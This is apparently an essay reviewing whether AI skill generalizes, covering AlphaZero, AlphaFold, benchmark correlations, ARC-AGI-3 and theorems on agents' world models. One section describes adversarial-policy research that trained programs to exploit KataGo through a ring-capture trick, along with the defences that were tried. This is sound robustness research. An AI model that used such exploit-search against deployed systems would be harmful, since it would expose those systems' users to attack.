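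The same procedure also produced programs for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and all three beat the strongest earlier programs they faced. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go, so the learning method was more general than any network it produced.

The method was still limited to problems that, like these games, can be practised many times and have a clear measure of success. Proving mathematical theorems can be such a problem, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The method would not work for running a school, because nobody can practise that millions of times and parents disagree about what counts as success.

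### Could AlphaZero become a general agent?

Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a game program can't begin to act in the wider world by improving itself, as some people have worried it might. They reason that an agent can learn new beliefs, but can acquire a new desire only by deriving it from one it already has or through an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may start to want vegetables after learning that they are healthy, but learning this would not create that desire in someone who didn't care about health.

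Jebari and Lundborg argue that to act in many different contexts, an agent needs "productive desires", meaning desires that can direct its behaviour in all of them. They also argue that an agent can't derive productive desires from unproductive ones. On this view, AlphaZero would still only play board games however much it improved.

This is right about AlphaZero, whose only possible actions are moves in a game, but its desires may not be the obstacle. A person who wanted only to win at chess would still have reasons to hire a coach, earn money for tournament fees and get enough sleep, because people know that these things help. The same desire can give more reasons to act to an agent that knows a lot about the world than to one that knows only about boards and pieces. If so, a chess program with much wider knowledge and more ways to act might not need a new desire before it had reasons to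 do things outside chess.

Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could build a general agent on purpose and acknowledge that they examined only one path to superintelligence. Their argument has little bearing on language models, which learn from text about almost everything and take their goals from the user's request. It also concerns agency rather than skill, since a system with no lasting desires could still answer questions about law, chemistry and cooking.

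### Superhuman programs that lose to bad players

Skill can fail to spread even within a single game. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary, another program that played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only how to beat it.

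KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions a move. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which would take over an hour each time on a good home computer.

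The adversary won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring. The adversary otherwise played terribly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

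KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. So it isn't always possible to rank players from weakest to strongest, even in one game with a clear score.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing these rings. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The table gives the results of adversaries trained or retrained for each case.

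| KataGo's defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

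Training the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people find the differences subtle and easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own habits may never learn what those habits cause it to miss. If they are right, the self-play that made these programs so strong also left them with a weakness that a beginner could avoid.

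These experiments tested KataGo more harshly than anyone could test a person. No grandmaster has faced an opponent who had practised for years against a frozen copy of the grandmaster's brain, and people might have strange weaknesses too. But a person who lost to the ring trick a few times would learn to watch for rings of any shape, while KataGo needed extensive retraining and still lost to slightly different ones.

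How much this reduces the program's usefulness depends on the user. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo to analyse ordinary games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness before they did. A program that approves bank transfers would be at greater risk, because criminals would search for its weaknesses.

### What people learned from the machines

A Go program can't apply its skill outside Go, but it can help people who study it play better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to rate 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better moves after such programs appeared. They also played more moves that had no precedent in the records, and these tended to be better than the new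 moves of earlier years. The timing is consistent with the programs having caused the improvement, but a comparison of periods can't exclude other causes, such as better teaching.

Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ways of playing, and kept those that another program could learn from examples and that did not appear in human games. Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. The experiment was small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but it suggests that even the best human players can learn from ideas extracted from a narrow system.

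Neither study tested whether the players got better at anything except their game, and research on chess lessons gives little reason to think they did. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of whether learning chess or music improves people's general thinking, and found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller benefits. Someone who is good at chess may well be good at mathematics, but practising one is not an efficient way to improve at the other.

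### AlphaFold outside the world of games

AlphaFold is a better test of how useful a narrow system can be. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In a 2020 competition on proteins whose shapes the organizers had not yet published, the second version of AlphaFold typically placed the backbone of the chain within about one ångström of its true position, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method was typically off by almost three ångströms.

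Google DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is very narrow, so a system doesn't need general intelligence to be very useful.

Outside researchers have checked AlphaFold's accuracy and its effect on research. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with experimental data and found many of them remarkably good, but some parts were wrong even where AlphaFold was highly confident. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses and Accelerate but Do Not Replace Experimental Structure Determination*. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind cites in its account of AlphaFold's impact, found that researchers who used the program submitted over 40% more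 new experimental structures. A good predicted structure can help researchers determine structures experimentally because it makes the data much easier to interpret. The figure may overstate the effect if laboratories that were already productive adopted AlphaFold sooner.

Evidence about drugs is more mixed. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know exactly how a molecule will fit. Karelina and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurately Can One Predict Drug Binding Modes Using AlphaFold Models?*, found that AlphaFold predicted the shape of the places where drugs attach much better than older models did. But its shapes were not significantly better than the older models' for predicting how drugs would sit in them. A small error in the wrong place can apparently spoil the fit. However, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold2 Structures Guide Prospective Ligand Discovery*,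 searched huge collections of molecules for ones that would attach to either of two proteins, and had about as much success with AlphaFold's structures as with experimental ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 addresses fit more directly, because it also predicts how proteins combine with small molecules.

Finding a molecule that fits the target protein is an early step in developing a drug. Researchers also have to know that blocking the protein would help against the disease, and then find out whether the molecule reaches the right tissue, whether it is poisonous and whether patients get better. *Why 90% of Clinical Drug Development Fails and How to Improve It?* (Sun et al., 2022) attributes 40 to 50% of failures in human trials to drugs that don't work well enough and about 30% to side effects. A better picture of the target protein does little to prevent most of these failures, and AlphaFold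 would need to predict what happens in whole patients to do so.

### Do the skills of general models rise together?

Unlike AlphaZero and AlphaFold, a single language model is trained on text from nearly every field. If skill spreads within such a system, models that do better on one kind of test should also do better on others, and they usually do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, relies on this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark, Epoch can estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. A model gets a high score by doing well on the hard ones.

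Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested whether one score is enough to summarize a model's benchmark results. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Epoch found one large component, which reflects that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The second component, which Epoch named after Anthropic's Claude models, was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. Models that score high on it tend to be good at long tasks with tools but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics.

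Other studies have found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the differences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews work by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor that accounted for 65.6%. An earlier study of 29 models, however, found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* warns that the number of factors may depend on which tests a researcher includes, because psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence and nobody has a comparable set for AI.

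*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On five of the benchmarks, a single component accounted for 90% of the differences between models. But scores for programming and for difficult knowledge questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.04.

A common factor also doesn't prove that learning one skill improves another. Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in athletics because large, rich countries can spend more on both, not because swimming practice makes people better at the javelin. Similarly, AI companies with more money can buy more computation, more programming exercises and more medical questions, so their models improve at both programming and medicine, even if neither skill helps the other.

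This effect can be large. Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of two parts, the developer's overall effort and something specific to the test, and that the specific parts are unrelated. Let E be the variance of effort between models, a measure of how widely it varies, and S the variance of the specific part, which is the same for every test. The correlation between any two tests is then

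E / (E + S).

If effort has three times the variance of the specific part, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.75, even though skill never spreads from one test to another. If comparing only models released in the same month by companies with similar budgets reduces the variance of effort to a third of the specific part's, the correlation falls to 0.25. Epoch AI warns about a version of this problem. Models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations between benchmarks that span long periods.

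If companies keep spending more on every skill at once, next year's model will probably be better at most things that people test, whatever the cause of the common factor. The cause matters a great deal for tasks that nobody tests or trains for. If skills support one another, models should improve at those tasks too, but if the common factor only reflects shared effort, they might hardly improve.

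An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing only the training data. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained models with and without computer code and tested them on tasks that involved no programming. The models trained with code were up to 8.2% better at reasoning in ordinary language than those trained only on text. This suggests that some skill does spread, but the gain is modest, and both fields depend on careful step-by-step thinking.

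Equal gains on the index also aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark designed to test how well a system handles situations it hasn't trained for. It consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win. The score depends on how many actions a system needs at each level compared with people, so a machine that finds the answer by chance after thousands of attempts gets little credit (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

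AI systems failed almost completely at first. The best score when the benchmark launched was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The Decoder reported that software built by hand around a model scored 97.1% on a game it was suited to and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Scores then rose quickly, to 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 later that month.

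ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. With this second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to take longer to catch up with people in the number of actions needed.

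The standard score is better for comparing models, because every company's model is tested under the same conditions. The higher score seems more relevant for judging what a customer can do with the system, since the customer also gets the memory features. Those features don't seem like an unfair advantage over people, who can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

By 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't give the harness used for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the result with the extra memory. The March scores therefore did not show a lasting limit on language models.

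The rise is weaker evidence that skill spreads by itself. Companies can't train on the official games, which are not public, but they can train on similar ones. The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 5 had improved much less on a private puzzle benchmark, and targeted training is one possible explanation. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

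Results on the older ARC-AGI-1, which uses still puzzles made of coloured grids, also show how uneven models can be.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 89.0% | 0.42% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 98.5% | 35.00% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 97.46% |

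Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did equally well on the puzzles, but Sonnet scored 28 times as high on the games. Part of the gap could come from different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did badly at these games. Its scores tripled when OpenAI changed the settings to let it retain its reasoning and condense its history, so the low scores were partly due to limited memory rather than limited ability.

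The newest models still have other gaps. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He is summarizing his own and other users' impressions, not measuring the model's performance. But Sam Altman also admitted at the release that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence" fairly describes such a system, even though its scores on most benchmarks rise together.

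### Many services instead of one mind

Perhaps no single system needs to be good at everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that broad ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited job with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and another check the designs. Some services would develop new ones for jobs that no existing service could do. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services" and argued that together the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do for people, without any one of them having wide-ranging goals of its own.

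Companies and universities already divide work among people with different skills, as a hospital employs both surgeons and accountants. A collection can also include the specialists that Goldfeder and colleagues favour.

The difficulty is in dividing up the work. Protecting a city from floods takes engineering, law and finance, and the cheapest wall may run through land that the city can't legally buy. Separate services could each do their part well and still produce a bad plan. Some service would need enough knowledge of all three fields to detect the conflict. Drexler allows for services that have very broad knowledge but do a limited job. A good translator, for example, needs to know something about almost everything that people write about. The proposal therefore still depends on some broad systems, and mainly avoids giving them broad goals.

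AI has partly developed as Drexler described. Companies sell access to their models as a service, and the models can use specialized programs for search or calculation. But the same language model often does the translating, programming and checking, because adapting one large model is easier than building hundreds of small ones.

A collection's breadth also depends on how easily it can add new specialists. Adding one for a new board game is easy because the program can practise against itself and count its wins. For a rare disease with 50 known patients, a service that develops other services would have little data to train a specialist on, and might wait years to find out whether the specialist's advice had helped.

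## Whether more capable agents hold a more complete model of the world

Each specialist in a collection of AI services could do its job while knowing almost nothing about the rest of the world. A single agent with many different goals may need to know more, and researchers have tried for more than fifty years to prove that it needs an accurate model of its surroundings. Their best results show that an agent that reliably achieves many goals must have information about whatever those goals depend on, but it can ignore everything else, however capable it is.

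### The good regulator theorem

The most famous result is the "good regulator" theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered anything that acts to keep outcomes under control, such as an airport's control tower or a hunter aiming at a pheasant. They concluded that successful control requires a model, so a brain that keeps its owner alive efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

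In their set-up, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Suppose that in one state, a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If A is the more common outcome overall, the regulator could make its outcomes more predictable by always choosing A in that state. So a regulator whose outcomes have the lowest possible entropy always produces the same outcome in a given state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but the regulator needs only one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes the same action whenever the system is in the same state.

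Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because each state of the system corresponds to one of the regulator's actions. By this definition, a roof is a model of the weather. It keeps the floor dry by doing the same thing in rain and sunshine, so each kind of weather corresponds to one "action". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition is far too permissive because it covers systems that don't use an internal model.

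The title overstates the theorem in other ways too. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator that isn't a model can succeed equally well if it is more complicated than necessary. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that their proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state, so it never has to infer that state. The theorem also measures success by how predictable outcomes are, not how good they are, so a broken heater that leaves a house equally cold every day counts as a perfect regulator. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, although people still dispute whether it proves what its title states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) doubts that the theorem is relevant to neural networks, because its premises are very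 unlikely to hold in real settings.

Researchers have tried at least twice to repair the theorem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) changed what counts as a model. In their version, an agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as information comes in. The proof doesn't require the agent to be simple, but the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer might describe a roof as believing only that the wind is too weak to tear it off.

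Wentworth changed the task instead. His agent observes something about the world and decides what to remember before it learns which problem it has to solve. It remembers as little as it can without doing worse. A student taking notes at a lecture is in a similar position. If the student knows the exam question in advance, a single line may be enough. If the question could be about anything in the lecture, and any difference in the content could change the best answer to some question, the student has to write all of it down. Wentworth proves that under these conditions the agent's memory must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that its first observation supports. The variety of possible problems forces the agent to keep a model, which skill at any single problem would not require.

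### How an agent's choices reveal what it knows

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a much stronger result in *General Agents Contain World Models*. It holds under three main assumptions, regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
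- A goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. If δ is 0.2, for example, the agent always has at least 80% of the best possible chance.

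Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that a robot's gripper will pick up a cup when it tries. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. The robot must press one of two buttons and then try ten times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if it picks up the cup at most r times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if it picks up the cup more than r times. A perfectly competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. When r is 0, that is nearly always the button on the right. As r goes up, the right button becomes less likely to lead to success, and at some point the robot switches to the left.

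If p is 0.7, the chance of six or fewer pick-ups is 35%, and the chance of seven or fewer is 62%. The robot therefore switches when r reaches 7. An observer who doesn't know p can infer that it lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts and a switch at 70, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. The observer can estimate all the probabilities that govern the environment by repeating the procedure for every action in every state. These estimates are a world model in the sense that they can be used to predict what will happen, and the observer got them entirely from the robot's choices.

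An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so its choices give a less exact estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is never further from p than

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The following table gives this maximum error when p is 0.5.

| Depth of goals (n) | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | At least half the best chance (δ = 0.5) | At least a tenth of the best chance (δ = 0.9) |
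|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving its goals must have accurate information if those goals are long enough. For instance, the chance of getting more than 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is less than one in a billion. An agent that bet on this outcome would have far less than a tenth of the best possible chance of success, so an agent that achieves a tenth must know enough to avoid the bet.

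The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at its goals even when no one could infer any useful limits on the probabilities from its choices. A doctor who only wants to give a patient the better of two pills has to know which is better, but not how often either works.

They also tested their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the conditions of the theorem. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on perfect consistency, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

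### A model of what the goals test

The theorem guarantees information only about things that the agent's goals depend on. The observer learned about the gripper from goals that involved picking up cups. If the robot is good at picking up cups but very bad at handling stairs, the theorem implies nothing about its knowledge of stairs.

The theorem also takes the list of states as given. In chess, a state records where the pieces are and whose move it is. A perfect chess player could have a complete model of this environment with no information about what the pieces are made of or whether the opponent is tired.

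An agent's model can miss rare events even among the listed states. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the maximum error for a perfect agent with goals of depth 1,001 is about 0.0014, which is larger than the probability itself. The theorem therefore allows the agent to treat the event as impossible. This may be harmless for a dropped cup, but not for an explosion. The theorem's goals only count success and failure, so they give an agent no more reason to learn about a disaster than about an equally likely minor failure.

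A capable agent can also lack some causal knowledge. In a building where the fire alarm and the sprinklers always go off together, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which one triggers the other. It would need to know this if somebody disconnected the alarm. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

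The theorem rules out a possible shortcut. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could react to what it senses without representing anything. Richens and colleagues show that such a machine can't be reliably good at a wide range of long goals unless it has also absorbed the information that a model would contain. One could still object that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, since nobody can bet well on the number of successes without information about the odds. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, or that it knows anything in a richer sense. It does imply that no agent can be reliably good at long goals in an environment whose behavior nobody can learn.

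### Agents that gamble or can't see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that randomize their choices, he has to assume that δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two buttons has at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything, so an observer learns nothing from its choices. If an agent always does better than this, an observer can still recover the probabilities, though less accurately than from an agent that doesn't randomize.

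He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The robot could choose between picking up the cup several times in a row and failing several times in a row. Suppose it prefers betting on seven successes in a row to betting on a single failure, but prefers betting on the failure to betting on eight successes in a row. The probability of success must then be between 0.797 and 0.812.

The result for agents that can't see everything holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require the agent to go anywhere on purpose. If it moves at random for long enough, it will try the right action in the right state as often as the goal requires. It needs information about the environment only for its first choice, when it decides which of two outcomes is more likely. This works because the agent has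 unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

It also works only because the goals refer to the true states. Suppose they refer to the agent's observations instead, and every state produces the same observation. The best way to act then doesn't depend on the hidden probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the agent's behaviour. An agent whose goals concern only its sensor readings may have no reason to learn what causes them.

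### Merging things that make no difference

Imagine a machine that handles four equally common kinds of parcel: fragile and local, fragile and foreign, sturdy and local, sturdy and foreign. If its only job is to pad the fragile ones, it can treat local and foreign parcels alike without making a mistake. If it must also send foreign parcels to the airport, it has to tell them apart from local ones, and until it does, it can only guess where to send each parcel.

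| What the machine can tell apart | Information | Correct padding | Correct destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile from sturdy | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Foreign fragile, foreign sturdy, and local parcels of either kind | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% |
| All four kinds | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from a model in *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), which examines all 15 ways to group four equally likely states. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but the cases in the table are easy to check by hand. The machine in the second row has more information than the one in the first, but it is worse at padding because it has the wrong information for that task.

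Having less information is not an advantage in itself. A machine that can tell all four kinds apart can do either job perfectly by ignoring whatever it doesn't need. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues note that adding distinctions to the ones an agent already has can never reduce the best result it can achieve, as long as they require no extra resources. In practice, they use resources such as memory, time or energy. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) models an organism that loses fitness both by making errors and by processing information. When processing reduces fitness less, the organism can make finer distinctions. But if its environment becomes more complex faster than its processing improves, its perception stalls at the threshold between coarse and fine.

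Similar reasoning applies to planning. A planning program gives each state a value, which is the total reward it expects to collect from that state onwards. To evaluate a way of acting, π, it calculates

(T v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where s is the present state, a is the action that π recommends, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and v is its value. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same answer to every calculation of this kind that the planner will perform.

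A model can pass this test and still be false. Suppose a delivery van's shortcut goes over a bridge half the time and through a tunnel the other half, depending on which road is open, and both routes take ten minutes. A model in which the shortcut always goes over the bridge will predict every arrival time correctly. Its error matters only when the van carries something too tall for the tunnel.

Grimm and colleagues show how quickly such freedom disappears. In an environment with ten states and two actions, it takes 180 independent numbers to describe what every action does in every state. If the planner has to evaluate two sufficiently different ways of acting, using five sufficiently different sets of values, at most 100 of those numbers remain free. With ten sets of values, none remain free, and only the true model is left. Wentworth's student and Richens and colleagues' robot illustrate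 a very similar lesson, that each new purpose rules out some false models and enough purposes rule out all of them.

Building a complete model may be a poor use of resources for an agent with limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues argue that such an agent should use its capacity to model the parts of the environment that affect its plans. They prove that a program that tries to match the environment as closely as possible can miss a model that would have been perfect for its purpose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, likewise writes that even an agent intended for many tasks doesn't need to model every aspect of its environment.

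### What MuZero learned

Google DeepMind's MuZero put this idea into practice. Unlike AlphaZero, which started with the rules of each game, MuZero learned its own substitute for them and used it to search for good moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero is trained to predict the reward, the value of a position and the best move. It doesn't have to be able to reconstruct the board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that nothing in the training directly tests whether the predicted next state is right.

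A model like this can be excellent for choosing moves and unsuitable for anything else. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model is not even fully value equivalent. Its errors grew quickly as it predicted further ahead, even for MuZero's own way of playing, and it was bad at predicting how well unfamiliar ways of playing would do. Good play therefore doesn't require a model that can judge other ways of playing, let alone one that includes everything about the game. This weakness would matter to a coach who wanted to use MuZero to analyse an unusual style.

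### Does evolution favour false perceptions?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that evolution favours perceptions that are useful rather than true. In their "interface theory", perception is like a computer desktop, where icons help people use the machine by hiding how it works. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) describes simulations by Mark, Marion and Hoffman in which agents that responded only to payoffs outcompeted agents that responded to the actual distribution of resources.

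Suppose, for example, that an animal needs a moderate amount of salt and its sense of taste can give only two signals. If the signals mean "less salt" and "more salt", each covers both good and bad amounts. If they mean "about right" and "wrong", the animal knows what to eat, even though it can't tell far too little salt from far too much. An animal with the second pair of signals does better, but only because taste is limited to two signals here. An animal that could taste every level of salt would eat equally well, setting aside the resources needed for a better tongue.

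Prakash and colleagues, including Hoffman, turned the idea into a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They compared a truth-first animal, which works out the most likely state of the world and acts on the payoff of that state, with a fitness-first animal, which acts on the payoff it can expect on average. If an animal can have N different perceptions, the chance that the fitness-first strategy is strictly better, taken over all possible payoffs, is at least (N − 3)/(N − 1). With 100 perceptions, this bound is about 98%. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) recounts their conclusion that truth-first animals die out and that every species is fitness-first.

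The theorem is correct about these two strategies, but its truth-first animal acts only on whatever is most likely to be true. Suppose a berry has a 60% chance of being ripe, in which case an animal that eats it gains 1 point, and a 40% chance of being poisonous, in which case the animal loses 10 points. The truth-first animal decides the berry is probably ripe and eats it, losing 3.4 points on average. The fitness-first animal leaves it alone. But an animal with accurate beliefs about both probabilities would leave it alone too, so the truth-first animal loses because it ignores its uncertainty, not because it tries to see the world accurately.

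Averaging over all possible payoffs is also questionable, as it is in the no-free-lunch theorem, because most possible payoffs have no pattern, unlike those in nature. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, which is about bees and bats, argues that animals need accurate internal models to find their way through space. An animal that misjudges where a branch is will fly into it. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects instead that the theorem is circular. Evolution favours whatever improves fitness, and the theorem doesn't specify which perceptions improve it.

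Berke and colleagues replied with simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). Their agents had to pursue several independent goals with a single perceptual system that couldn't adjust to the current goal. As the number of goals increased, evolution came to favour accurate perception. The salt-eating animal would face the same pressure if it also had to find fresh water. Water is drinkable when it contains very little salt, so the animal would need to distinguish too little salt from too much.

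The condition that perception can't adjust to each goal matters because an animal with one kind of taste for eating and another for drinking could serve both goals with two crude interfaces. Having many goals also doesn't help an agent perceive a feature of the world that is irrelevant to all of them. For example, people pursue many different goals but can't see ultraviolet light, which bees use to find nectar.

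### Do trained models converge on reality?

Researchers can look for the same pressure in large AI models. Predicting text involves many tasks, because people write about nearly everything. Zhu points out that some passages describe an action before its result and others describe the result first, so the same training can teach a model to predict in both directions.

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that AI models become more alike as they become more capable, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that fewer ways of representing the world will work for many tasks than for a few. To test the idea, they measured whether two models treat the same items as similar, such as whether both place a picture of a lake closest to pictures of rivers and ponds. Among 78 vision models, those that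 could do more tasks were more alike. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely, even though they had learned from words rather than pictures.

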